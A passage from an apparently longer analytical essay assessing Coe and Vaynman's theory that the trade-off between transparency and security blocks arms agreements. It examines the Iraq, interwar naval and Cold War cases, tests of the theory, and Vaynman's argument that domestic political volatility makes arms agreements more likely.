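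He also found values for which better verification slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. In that case the improved system works best for an observer that accuses cautiously, so the observer becomes more cautious and the other side cheats more. Both sides still prefer the improved system. This effect has no equivalent in the Coe–Vaynman model, where better detection with no loss of security can only help to keep B honest.

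#### States as single actors

The model assumes that A and B each have one set of interests and one opinion. O'Neill gives a reason to doubt the single opinion, since people who start with different expectations can rationally disagree about the same evidence. In his improved system, a "guilty" signal is 7.6 times as likely from a cheater as from an honest state. After that signal, an official who had thought there was a 5 per cent chance of cheating should put it at about 29 per cent. A colleague who started at 50 per cent should put it at 88 per cent, so the two will disagree about whether to keep the treaty.

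The model also leaves out conflicts of interest within a state. In the model, B accepts any deal that leaves it better off, but in practice an army that would lose money or status under the deal may be able to block it. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic fights over arms control are so bitter mainly because the trade-off makes each side refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That may explain why hawks who worry about cheating oppose deals, but it doesn't explain opposition from people who would lose their budgets even if nobody cheated.

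#### Cheap inspections

Coe and Vaynman leave out the budgetary cost of inspections because they consider it tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. In the example, though, inspections that cost more than about 0.02 a period, only a fifth of what B pays to arm, would rule out a deal even with perfect detection and no trade-off.

The evidence from real treaties is more reassuring. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated the cost to the United States of five agreements then under negotiation or awaiting ratification, including START and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Compliance and on-site inspection would cost a one-time $0.6–3.0 billion and then $0.2–0.7 billion a year, while cuts in forces and procurement would eventually save at least $9 billion a year. Even the highest yearly estimate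 is about 8 per cent of those savings. The estimate excludes any additional satellites, which could cost about $1.5 billion each.

But a year later the office's director, Reischauer (1991), told the Senate that START alone would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year compared with the government's plans at the time, and that the costs of monitoring and compliance could offset some or all of this. The savings were small because the government had already planned most of the cuts. Compared with its plans of January 1990, before those cuts, START's limits would have saved nearly $7 billion a year. So whether inspections are cheap relative to the savings depends on what the state would have built without the treaty, which also determines the surplus in the model.

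### When both sides can arm

In most rivalries both states can arm and both want to inspect. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and get similar results, but the conditions are stricter. For a closed deal, each state needs a reward large enough to outweigh its own temptation, and the surplus has to cover both rewards. In the one-sided example, detection of 0.74 was just enough because B could receive the entire surplus of 1. If A were as tempted as B, and B could monitor A equally well, the surplus would have to be 2. Even if each side learns about as much as it reveals, the two effects don't cancel out, because a state planning to attack can first expel the other side's inspectors and keep what its own have learned. A deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state, even if it is mild for the other.

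This makes talks between an open society and a closed one especially awkward. The open state has less to fear from inspectors than the closed one does, because its rival can already learn a lot from newspapers and public budgets. It also needs inspections more, since it can see little of the closed state from outside.

### Ways around the trade-off

#### A third party

A neutral monitor could have full access to B and tell A only whether B is complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to build superintelligent AI, similarly describes the ideal as verification that reveals only compliance. In the example, the monitor has to bring *s* below about 0.54, so it doesn't have to be perfectly discreet.

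Either side may distrust the monitor. A may suspect that it will conceal evidence of cheating, and B may suspect that A's spies have joined its staff. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the longest experience as a monitor. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states feared that its inspectors would engage in industrial espionage, and Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules. The agency reports that it has had no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970, and no complaint about one from any government it inspects. This is a good record, but it is the agency's own account and would not include spies who were never detected. Most of the secrets at stake were also commercial, and a state may worry more about its missile bases.

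#### Better sensors

In the example, if satellites or other means raised A's own chance of detecting cheating from 0.4 to 0.75, the two sides would reach a deal without B admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suspect that overhead photography and electronic eavesdropping help explain the rise in arms agreements after 1950, though better records account for part of it.

Better sensors do not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* distinguishes three effects. A sensor that works from outside a country makes deals easier, because it would operate with or without a treaty. A sensor that works inside the country helps only if the host can be sure what it records, which is easier with a fixed camera, whose line of sight and resolution are known, than with a human inspector, who can't avoid looking around. But to prove that an advanced device collects nothing else, its owner may have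 to reveal how it works, so an old and familiar instrument may be more acceptable than a better one. Third, technology can help the monitored state hide things. If B gets better at hiding violations, A needs more access to achieve the same detection, but if B gets better at hiding its other secrets, inspections become safer and *s* falls. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* predicts that most new methods of concealment will do both.

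Satellites can help even when inspections are still necessary, because once anyone can buy pictures of a base, its location is no longer a secret that inspectors could reveal.

Some researchers try to limit what a check can reveal. An information barrier lets a device examine a warhead and display only the permitted result. A zero-knowledge proof can show that two warheads are the same without revealing their design. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a method for declarations. A state commits to a complete list of its sites and weapons, in a form that it can't later change, but reveals the sensitive entries in stages as inspections and diplomacy advance. This limits what the other side learns if talks collapse partway, but it eventually sees the whole list if they succeed, so the method only delays the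 exposure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written shortly before New START expired, proposes to verify nuclear limits without sending anyone on site, using what it calls "cooperative technical means". In the model, this would still be an open deal because it depends on B's cooperation, but it aims for a lower *s* than on-site inspections.

#### More open societies

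Openness makes a state easier to monitor from outside, which raises τc, and leaves fewer secrets for inspectors to find, which lowers *s*. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect two open societies that are adversaries to reach agreements more often than other pairs. This prediction will be hard to test, because open societies are seldom rivals. Openness is also the slowest remedy, because a government that depends on secrecy to stay in power is unlikely to give it up for an arms agreement.

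#### Banning the civilian version

Coe and Vaynman also note that when a weapon is hard to tell apart from a civilian product, states could ban both, an option their model leaves out. Between the world wars, for example, states could have banned all mechanized vehicles. Spies might then have been enough to check compliance, since any truck would have been a violation. But states would have had to give up trucks, and they would accept such a ban only if they valued the civilian product less than avoiding the arms race.

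## Testing the monitoring explanation: Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their model on talks about Iraq's weapons, the great powers' forces between the world wars, and the American and Soviet arsenals. The model predicts a closed deal when a state's own intelligence is good enough, an open deal when inspections are necessary but fairly harmless, and no deal when inspections are both necessary and dangerous. The table shows how Coe and Vaynman judge seven attempts to reach a deal.

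| Attempt | Was a state's own intelligence enough? | Danger from inspections | Predicted and actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | Severe | No deal |
| Capital ships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Not relevant | Closed deal |
| Air and land forces between the wars | No | Severe | No deal |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | No | Severe | No deal |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Not relevant | Closed deal |
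| First INF talks, early 1980s | No | Severe | No deal |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Mild | Open deal |

All seven outcomes match the predictions, but Coe and Vaynman already knew how each attempt had ended when they judged the danger of inspections, which makes the match weaker evidence. The test's reliability depends on the documents that show what officials thought at the time.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

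After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent an inspection body, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq obstructed many inspections. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States led an invasion. Investigators then concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both sides would have been better off if Iraq had stayed disarmed and let the Americans confirm it.

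A closed deal was clearly out of reach. Before 1991 Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon without American intelligence realising how close, and it still had the experts to restart the programme. Coe and Vaynman write that outsiders learned of other hidden programmes only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. That claim gives UNSCOM too little credit. In July 1995, a month before the defection, its inspectors had pushed Iraq into admitting that it had produced biological warfare agents.

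Coe and Vaynman rely mainly on a 2018 article by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz as evidence that inspections endangered Saddam's regime. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings are good evidence because the speakers were not addressing an outside audience.

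Many people have instead believed that Saddam kept his disarmament ambiguous to deter Iran. Koblentz's conclusion that there is no evidence for this is too strong. In 2004 Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. He was a prisoner and may have been shaping his story. If he was telling the truth, inspections were still dangerous to Iraq, but the danger came from a country outside the talks, and the model does not include such countries.

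Iraq also had reason to doubt that complying would gain it anything. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. In the model, a state refrains from arming because its rival rewards restraint. If Saddam expected no reward, the talks could have failed even with harmless inspections.

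Coe and Vaynman believe that inspections would have satisfied Washington if they had been intrusive enough. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, which established after the invasion that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. But the group worked in an occupied country where it could question captured officials, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have proved while Saddam was in power.

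Coding Iraq as "no deal" is also debatable. Inspectors worked there from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002, and Iraq got rid of its weapons. A coder who asked whether the weapons were eliminated would record a success.

### Ships, aircraft and armies between the wars

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. French and American officials also thought large warships were hard to hide. The Washington and London treaties therefore limited large warships without providing for inspections.

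The Admiralty was too confident that it could detect what rivals were building. In the late 1930s Germany built the battleship *Bismarck* more than 6,000 tons heavier than the 35,000 tons it declared to Britain. Japan, which had left the naval treaties by then, kept the size of the battleship *Yamato*'s guns secret through much of the Second World War. The naval treaties therefore depended on officials believing their spies could detect more than they actually could.

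Aircraft and armies were harder to count. The British worried that a factory making commercial planes could switch to bombers, and that conscription gave France a reserve of trained mechanics for its air force. The British and French governments both thought Allied inspections in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had shown that close supervision could solve this. They were partly wrong, because in the mid-1920s Germany began secretly training military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Still, France insisted on inspections in any agreement on air or land forces, and Britain resisted them.

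British cabinet papers are the best evidence for the trade-off in this period. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". These discussions were private, so the ministers were not making up an excuse to give foreign governments. But their main fear was that France, which Britain had promised to defend against German attack, would see that the promise was worth little. In the model, inspections are dangerous because the inspecting state may exploit what it learns. American fears that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines fit the model better.

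Coe and Vaynman conclude that British resistance to inspections defeated the attempts at general disarmament, but this leaves out how the talks ended. In October 1933 the British foreign secretary presented a plan, worked out with the other Western powers, that would have begun with several years of international supervision. Germany left the conference the same day because it wanted equality in arms sooner. By then the countries disagreed at least as much about how strong each should be as about inspections.

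The naval talks are a second difficulty for the model. In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers and failed, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones. Spies could count cruisers nearly as easily as battleships, so the model predicts a deal. The three countries agreed three years later, although cruisers had become no easier to count.

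Another explanation of the pattern is that states limited weapons suited to attack and kept those suited to defence. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the British and American records they searched. Delegates discussed the distinction, but each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### The missile freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites.

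American officials had doubts about their own proposal in 1964. One of them later told the journalist John Newhouse that the Americans had found mutual inspection no more acceptable than the Soviets had. A document from that year warned that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn how American warheads worked. According to the State Department's *Summary of Actions*, senior officials decided at one meeting to leave re-entry vehicles and guidance systems off the list of missile parts to be controlled. The summary does not give their reason, but the decision fits the theory. The same officials asked for a secret annex on "the risks of compromise to intelligence sources". This was a separate danger, since the United States could expose its own spying just by explaining how it would check compliance.

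A similar problem came up that December, when officials considered a complete ban on nuclear tests. According to a government history released by the LBJ Library (2025), Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson did not see how the United States could get assurances about peaceful nuclear explosions without revealing the technology of its own devices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to give up inspections until better detection methods were "in being and proven".

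There is less evidence from the Soviet side. In March 1964, responding to an American suggestion about inspecting closed nuclear plants, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, described his government's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. A closed plant probably has fewer secrets than a working missile factory, so his remark suggests a general rule more than the site-by-site weighing of risks that the theory describes.

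The appendix also gets the timing wrong. It dates SALT I to 1979, fifteen years after the freeze proposal, and says that the change in between was the launch of American spy satellites. SALT I was signed in 1972, eight years after the proposal. An American satellite first returned photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, before the freeze was proposed, though satellites took sharper pictures by 1972.

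A change in what the two sides agreed to limit probably mattered more. The freeze would have covered missiles, which can sit unseen in a factory. SALT I covered launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. This is the most convincing part of the comparison, because negotiators fitted the limit to what they could check for themselves.

It does not show that monitoring decided whether there would be a limit. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze would have kept it there. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains SALT I without mentioning monitoring. By his account, the Soviet Union was building rapidly towards parity, and President Nixon wanted to cap that growth. The backlash against the Vietnam War made it hard for him to compete by building more, and in August 1969 his missile defence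 programme survived in the Senate by one vote. He also needed a foreign policy success before the 1972 election. According to a State Department history, relations between the superpowers were poor for much of the time between the two negotiations because the Soviet leaders who replaced Khrushchev in late 1964 reacted with hostility to the Vietnam War.

Documents from 1967 contain both explanations. An American note published by the National Security Archive (1967) suggests finding out what the two sides could verify with "unilateral systems", and also argues that they had reached rough parity. In an August 1967 letter, also in the National Security Archive, an American official in Moscow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk about a talk with Dobrynin on limiting missile defences. The official had told Dobrynin that the Soviet government must have misunderstood American purposes, and that the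 United States was "not trying to freeze an advantage". He presumably said this because he thought the Soviets might suspect it.

Satellites improved while the Soviet arsenal was catching up, so this pair of cases can't separate the effects of the two changes. The lack of a limit on warheads per missile can't separate them either. Satellites could not count the warheads on each missile, but Cameron describes multiple-warhead technology as an area where the Nixon administration wanted to stay ahead.

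### The INF talks

Coe and Vaynman divide the talks on intermediate-range missiles into a failed round from 1980 to 1983 and a successful one from 1985 to 1987. In the first, they write, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", which both sides came to see as too dangerous. In the second, American officials proposed narrower inspections, and the two countries signed a treaty.

The dates undermine this comparison. The United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in March 1987, the same month as the press article that the appendix cites for the proposal. The first talks had already ended in November 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out as new American missiles arrived in Western Europe. The two sides had been arguing about how many missiles each could have and whether British and French missiles should count. Inspections were a minor issue, so the failure of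 those talks is poor evidence for the trade-off.

The evidence is better for what happened during 1987. As a treaty became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States as American inspectors would have in the Soviet Union. Critics called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop all on-site inspections. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, later wrote that the more certain one side tries to be about the other, the more it risks its own secrets.

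The treaty allowed each side to watch only one missile plant continuously. At the Soviet plant, the Americans had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. They used an X-ray device to measure the second stage without opening the container, so they did not see the rest of the permitted missile. Soviet officials later complained that the device's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed, which suggests they took the risk to their secrets seriously.

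Changing the limit also made monitoring easier. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the hundred warheads that each side had still planned to keep. After that, any missile of the banned type that an inspector or satellite detected would be a violation, and the United States reduced its inspection demands the next month. Coe and Vaynman's model implies the opposite, that a limit of zero would need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

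In August 1986 the Soviet Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces. The head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were, but the political leaders outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman judge the danger as mild, because they think exposure would have embarrassed the army with little effect on the balance of power. Yet they judge it as severe in the British case, where ministers feared that inspectors would find empty stores. An enemy could exploit either weakness, and the clearest difference between the cases is that the Soviet one ended in a treaty.

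It is therefore hard to tell whether inspections had become safer for the Soviet Union or its leaders had become more willing to accept the risk. Vaynman's later book gives a more political account of the treaty.

### What the 40 per cent measures

Coe and Vaynman calculate that their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of global arming, using inflation-adjusted military spending from the National Military Capabilities data. They do not list the states and years they counted. This matters most for Iraq, whose budget was tiny compared with America's. If the total includes all American military spending from 1990 to 2003, most of the money in the Iraqi "race" had little to do with Iraq.

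The figure measures how large the chosen cases are by spending. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off is common enough to explain "a substantial portion of all failures to control arms", but the figure does not measure the share of failures. If rivals failed to limit their arms in 50 contests over the two centuries, the three settings would make up 6 per cent of those failures, however much money they involved. The trade-off also did not cause all the spending in those settings. If it blocked limits on a quarter of that money, it would account for about 10 per cent of global arming.

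Spending is also heavily concentrated in rich countries in the twentieth century. A nineteenth-century arms race between two small states hardly affects the total, although it tests the theory as well as a race between large ones.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differ in period, weapons and type of state. This is a reasonable way to test whether a mechanism operates in more than one place, but it can't establish how often the mechanism operates. In every setting at least one government proposed limits, so the cases leave out races in which nobody started talks. In the Anglo-French naval race of 1840 to 1866, for example, each side could see the other's ships and neither proposed a limit. This race is hard to explain with the theory, which predicts a deal whenever monitoring is good enough and the temptation to cheat is not too great.

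Huntington's list allows a rough check. The three races that ended in an agreement were all naval, as the theory suggests, but seven of the twelve finished races were naval, so three agreements distributed at random would all fall in naval races about 16 per cent of the time. The four naval races without a closing agreement also need another explanation. The Anglo-German talks of 1912, for example, broke down because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war.

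Officials may also cite espionage because it is a respectable reason to refuse inspections. The Soviet Union rejected inspections as spying for decades, but according to an American analysis from 1963, Soviet leaders also objected to any authority on their territory that they did not control. The Americans sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe for themselves, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Someone coding a dataset from public statements would record many disputes about inspections that neither side meant seriously.

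Private documents written before a negotiation are better evidence. In 1951, for example, the CIA secretly estimated which side would learn more from mutual inspections. It concluded that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman have many such documents from London and Washington, but few from Moscow before the 1980s. Their evidence shows convincingly that governments recognised this trade-off and designed agreements around it. Their evidence that the trade-off was the deciding reason for failure is weaker overall, though Iraq is the strongest case.

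The journal's page for the article lists no replies. Competing explanations come from histories of particular treaties, such as Cameron's. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements served disarmament, stability and advantage together, and uses the ABM Treaty as its example. Coe and Vaynman respond that wanting an advantage does not explain why agreements are rare. The ABM Treaty is consistent with both explanations, because the large radars that missile defence needed were easy to see from space.

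An article in War on the Rocks agrees that arms control must balance transparency against secrecy. It also finds that agreements are possible in tense periods. This is evidence against the view that agreements depend on good relations, but it does not show that they depend on monitoring.

### What a statistical test would require

A fair test would start with pairs of rivals, including those that never negotiated, and divide each pair's history by type of weapon. India and Pakistan, for example, would have separate entries for missiles, tanks and warships. The researcher would record each entry as a closed deal, an open deal or no deal.

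Coders would then rate how easily each side could watch the weapon from outside and how much inspectors would learn about other things. They should use only evidence dated before the outcome, and preferably not know the outcome, so that they don't judge the risk from inspections to be mild because there was a treaty. The test would also need to measure rival explanations, such as the balance of forces, changes of leader and the state of relations between the two countries.

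The small number of cases makes the monitoring explanation hard to test. If rivals limited easily visible weapons in 40 per cent of contests and hidden ones in 15 per cent, a researcher would need about 49 independent contests of each kind, or 98 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Huntington's list has 13 contests and Gibler and colleagues' has 71 races. Contests in the same war or between the same two states are not independent, so the researcher would need more than 98.

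Spy satellites may offer a better test. From 1960 they made silos, shipyards and large bases easier to watch, but they helped much less with monitoring stored warheads or laboratory work. If the difficulty of monitoring is what prevents agreements, then after 1960 states with satellites should have agreed to limit visible weapons more often, relative to hidden ones. Comparing the two kinds of weapon would remove the effect of a general improvement in relations, which should make limits on both more likely. It would not remove the effect of parity if the superpowers reached parity first in the weapons that satellites could see.

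## What else predicts an agreement

How hard a weapon is to monitor usually changes slowly, but rivals can go from deadlock to a treaty within a few years. In 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks with the United States on medium-range missiles. Four years later the two countries signed a treaty banning those missiles, although they had become no easier to count. Vaynman's book attributes much of the timing to political upheaval inside the rival states. Other writers emphasise opposition at home, the pursuit of advantage, incompatible aims, or governments' reluctance to open talks.

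### Why uncertainty might help

Many theories of international relations treat uncertainty about a rival as a cause of war and an obstacle to cooperation. Vaynman argues that it also makes arms agreements more likely. The main source of uncertainty in her account is *domestic political volatility*, meaning significant changes in a state's politics, such as a change of leader or a wave of unrest, that could lead to a new foreign policy.

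The effect of a new government depends on what the rivals expected of each other beforehand. If they expected restraint, they didn't need a written agreement. A new government makes them less sure, so they *hedge* by writing the rules down and adding light monitoring, such as notices and self-reporting. If they expected cheating, they had no agreement because none seemed worth the danger. A new government creates some chance that the rival will comply, so they take the *risk* of an agreement, but only with heavy monitoring.

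An invented example shows how both paths work. Suppose a state values unlimited competition at 0, and informal restraint at 10 if its rival complies and −20 if the rival cheats. Monitoring reduces the gain if the rival complies but limits the damage if it cheats, so a lightly monitored agreement is worth 8 or −8, and a heavily monitored one is worth 4 or −2.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
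|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −8.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 | Heavy monitoring |
| 90% | −17.0 | −6.4 | −1.4 | No limits |

A state hedges when it raises its estimate of the chance that a rival is hostile from 10 to 30 per cent, and takes a risk when it lowers that estimate from 90 to 60 per cent. In both cases, the state has not changed its mind about whether the rival is probably hostile. This is why Vaynman says an agreement does not require trust, or even a belief that the new leader is better than the last.

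The example is simpler than her model, in which both states' choices matter, but it shows how her theory fits with the transparency–security trade-off. If inspections also exposed secrets worth 1 to the state, heavy monitoring at 60 per cent would be worth −0.6, and the state would choose no limits. The hedging state would be unaffected because it didn't need inspectors. A severe trade-off should therefore block the second path much more than the first.

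A small change in the estimate may not make an agreement more likely. A fall from 90 to 70 per cent, for example, still leaves no agreement worth signing. If a new leader makes a rival's hostility plainer, the estimate moves away from the middle and an agreement becomes less likely.

### The statistical study

Vaynman tests this with pairs of states observed year by year. She measures volatility from above by changes of chief executive or cabinet, and from below by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Much of this data comes from the Cross-National Time-Series dataset, which records political events by country and year.

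Her first question is whether a pair signed an agreement at all. For a yes-or-no outcome she uses a logit model, which in outline is

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = α + β*V* + the effects of other variables

where *p* is the chance that the pair signs in a given year and *V* is 1 if the year was volatile and 0 if not. The number *e*^β is the *odds ratio*. If it is 2, volatility doubles the odds of an agreement when the other variables stay the same. Those variables include the balance of power.

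Her second question is which kind of agreement the pair chose: none, one with low-level information provisions, or one with high-level provisions. A multinomial logit compares each kind of agreement with no agreement. A generalized ordered logit ranks the three outcomes and lets the effect of volatility differ at each step. An ordinary ordered model would force the effect to be the same at every step, so it couldn't test a theory in which volatility leads some pairs to light monitoring and others to heavy monitoring.

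In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely after controlling for other determinants of arms control. As she had predicted, the effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship. The abstract gives only the direction of these effects, but the appendix reports their sizes as odds ratios, which a forecaster has to convert before adjusting a base rate.

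The conversion is easy to get wrong because an average rate already includes many volatile years. If each state in a pair is volatile in 30 per cent of years, independently of the other, at least one of them is volatile in 51 per cent of years. The next table assumes that half of all years are volatile. It applies hypothetical odds ratios to two average rates. Rivals reached a new agreement in roughly 1.8 per cent of dyad-years, and Washington and Moscow signed a missile treaty in 8.6 per cent of years.

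| Odds ratio | Average rivals, calm year | Average rivals, volatile year | Washington–Moscow, calm year | Washington–Moscow, volatile year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 12.6% |

Even if volatility triples the odds of an agreement, ordinary rivals still have less than a 3 per cent chance of reaching one in a given year. Volatility can therefore be a weak basis for predicting an agreement even if it helps cause them.

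#### How robust the result is

Vaynman analyzes monitoring with both the multinomial and the ordered models. She also considers other explanations for the results, including spreading international norms, satellites, nuclear weapons and whether both states are democracies. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on the choice of model, but they cannot establish the effect of volatility.

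Riots could lead to an agreement in two ways. They may make a rival unsure what the government will do next, as the theory requires. They may also show that the government needs money for food subsidies and would welcome a cheaper army, in which case the cost of arming leads to the agreement. Vaynman herself says that unrest can signal a new trade-off between social welfare and the military. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare unrest over prices with unrest that has little to do with the budget.

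Large treaties are another difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, a year of mass protests in many countries. A dataset that counted it once for every pair of signatories would record many agreements in volatile dyad-years, although they all came from one negotiation. The result is more convincing if it still holds when each treaty is counted only once.

Whether the upheaval is past or still to come also matters. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government may lose an election before they end, and any later government would renegotiate from the existing agreement. In the model, the threat of defeat sometimes makes a deal more likely and sometimes makes the talks fail. A measure that records only past changes of government would miss this effect.

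### Two cases

#### Medium-range missiles, 1987

Vaynman's book opens in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, where President Reagan's advisers gave him a list of unresolved points in the draft INF Treaty, with verification at the top. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to limit arms. Gorbachev's advisers had doubts too. In late 1986 they had written memos on Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections, trying to judge what his weakness meant.

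She argues that American officials were fairly sure in the early 1980s that Moscow would cheat, and that Gorbachev's arrival made them less sure. They became willing to sign, but only with intrusive inspections. Those inspections are her best evidence that officials were still uncertain, because if they had simply decided that Gorbachev was trustworthy, they could have accepted lighter ones.

*Arms Control After New START*, an article on Just Security, argues instead that the INF Treaty and START I were possible because the Cold War was ending, as ideological confrontation eased and the Soviet Union changed from within. This also explains the inspections, since the Soviet government had to become more open before it would accept them. The two explanations differ on what American officials believed in 1987. The quarrel among Reagan's advisers supports Vaynman's, because officials who knew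 that the rivalry was ending would have had less to argue about.

The timing fits her theory less well. Soviet leaders died in November 1982, February 1984 and March 1985, and the first change of leader came a year before the talks collapsed. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office, the two governments agreed to resume negotiations. Vaynman discusses why his arrival differed from the earlier successions, including the wider shake-up of people and policy that followed it. She may be right, but a dataset that codes a change of leader as yes or no would code all three successions the same way.

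#### The Lahore Declaration, 1999

Vaynman's example of hedging is India and Pakistan, which had a modest détente in the 1990s. Nawaz Sharif became Pakistan's prime minister again in 1997, and the Hindu nationalist BJP took power in India in 1998. In February 1999 the two countries signed the Lahore Declaration and a memorandum in which they promised, among other things, to warn each other of missile tests. Neither document provided for inspections. Vaynman thinks governments make such agreements when they have been getting along tolerably but are no longer sure that this will last.

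The obvious alternative explanation is that India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and wanted to avoid an accident. India's government changed within two months of its tests, so this case can't show whether the new government or the tests led to the agreement. Calling the earlier relationship informal is also a stretch, since the two countries had agreed in writing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

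The Lahore agreement did not lead to much restraint. By May 1999 Indian troops were fighting Pakistani forces that had crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil. But the promise about missile tests survived the war, and the two countries made it a separate agreement in 2005.

Her example of risk after war is the 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel. Food riots had shaken Egypt in January 1977, and Menachem Begin's Likud party won Israel's election that May. The two recent enemies accepted close monitoring in Sinai.

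### Opposition at home

Treaties can become possible after political upheaval or fail because of political opposition. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argued that domestic politics had limited arms control as much as any other factor. He thought that monitoring problems, different force structures and Soviet obstinacy were serious obstacles, but that negotiators had found ways around them.

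Miller draws his examples from the United States. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not support more and he did not expect the Senate to approve a treaty without their support. Nixon and Kissinger did not seek a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I, partly because the Pentagon opposed one. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, regretted that the United States had never been willing to negotiate seriously about such a ban, though Kissinger blamed the Soviets. President Carter could not get SALT II ratified. Miller suspected that domestic opposition also constrained Soviet leaders. The Soviets had privately told the Carter administration that Leonid Brezhnev "spilled political blood" to get an earlier accord.

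Two of these three cases produced treaties that entered into force, so they count as successes in every list of agreements, even though domestic opposition made the treaties narrower. Such opposition should therefore affect the content of agreements more than their number, and most of its effect won't show up in a base rate of signatures.

The partial test ban also fits the monitoring explanation, since it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The generals' doubts about detection were one reason they resisted a wider ban. Warheads on missiles were also hard to count by satellite. In both cases domestic opponents were partly arguing about verification, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

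A government can also win over a treaty's domestic opponents with concessions. *The Ratification Premium* examines what a dovish president would have to concede to win support for a treaty that a hawk could pass more easily. To gain the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 test ban treaty, Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests. Before the Senate approved New START in 2010, the Obama administration planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex. If such concessions usually work, opposition blocks few treaties but makes governments concede more to pass them, and some of the money that a limit saves is spent on other weapons.

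### Looking for an advantage

Rivals may also fail to agree because each wants a treaty that leaves it ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats advantage as a normal aim of negotiation. It links this aim to a theory of peace in which aggressive states cause wars, so limits should favour states content with the existing order. Its examples include the Washington Treaty's ratio of ten to six against Japan. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the United States sought such an advantage from the start of the Cold War. It had a head start in nuclear weapons, so a freeze at almost any point would have preserved its lead.

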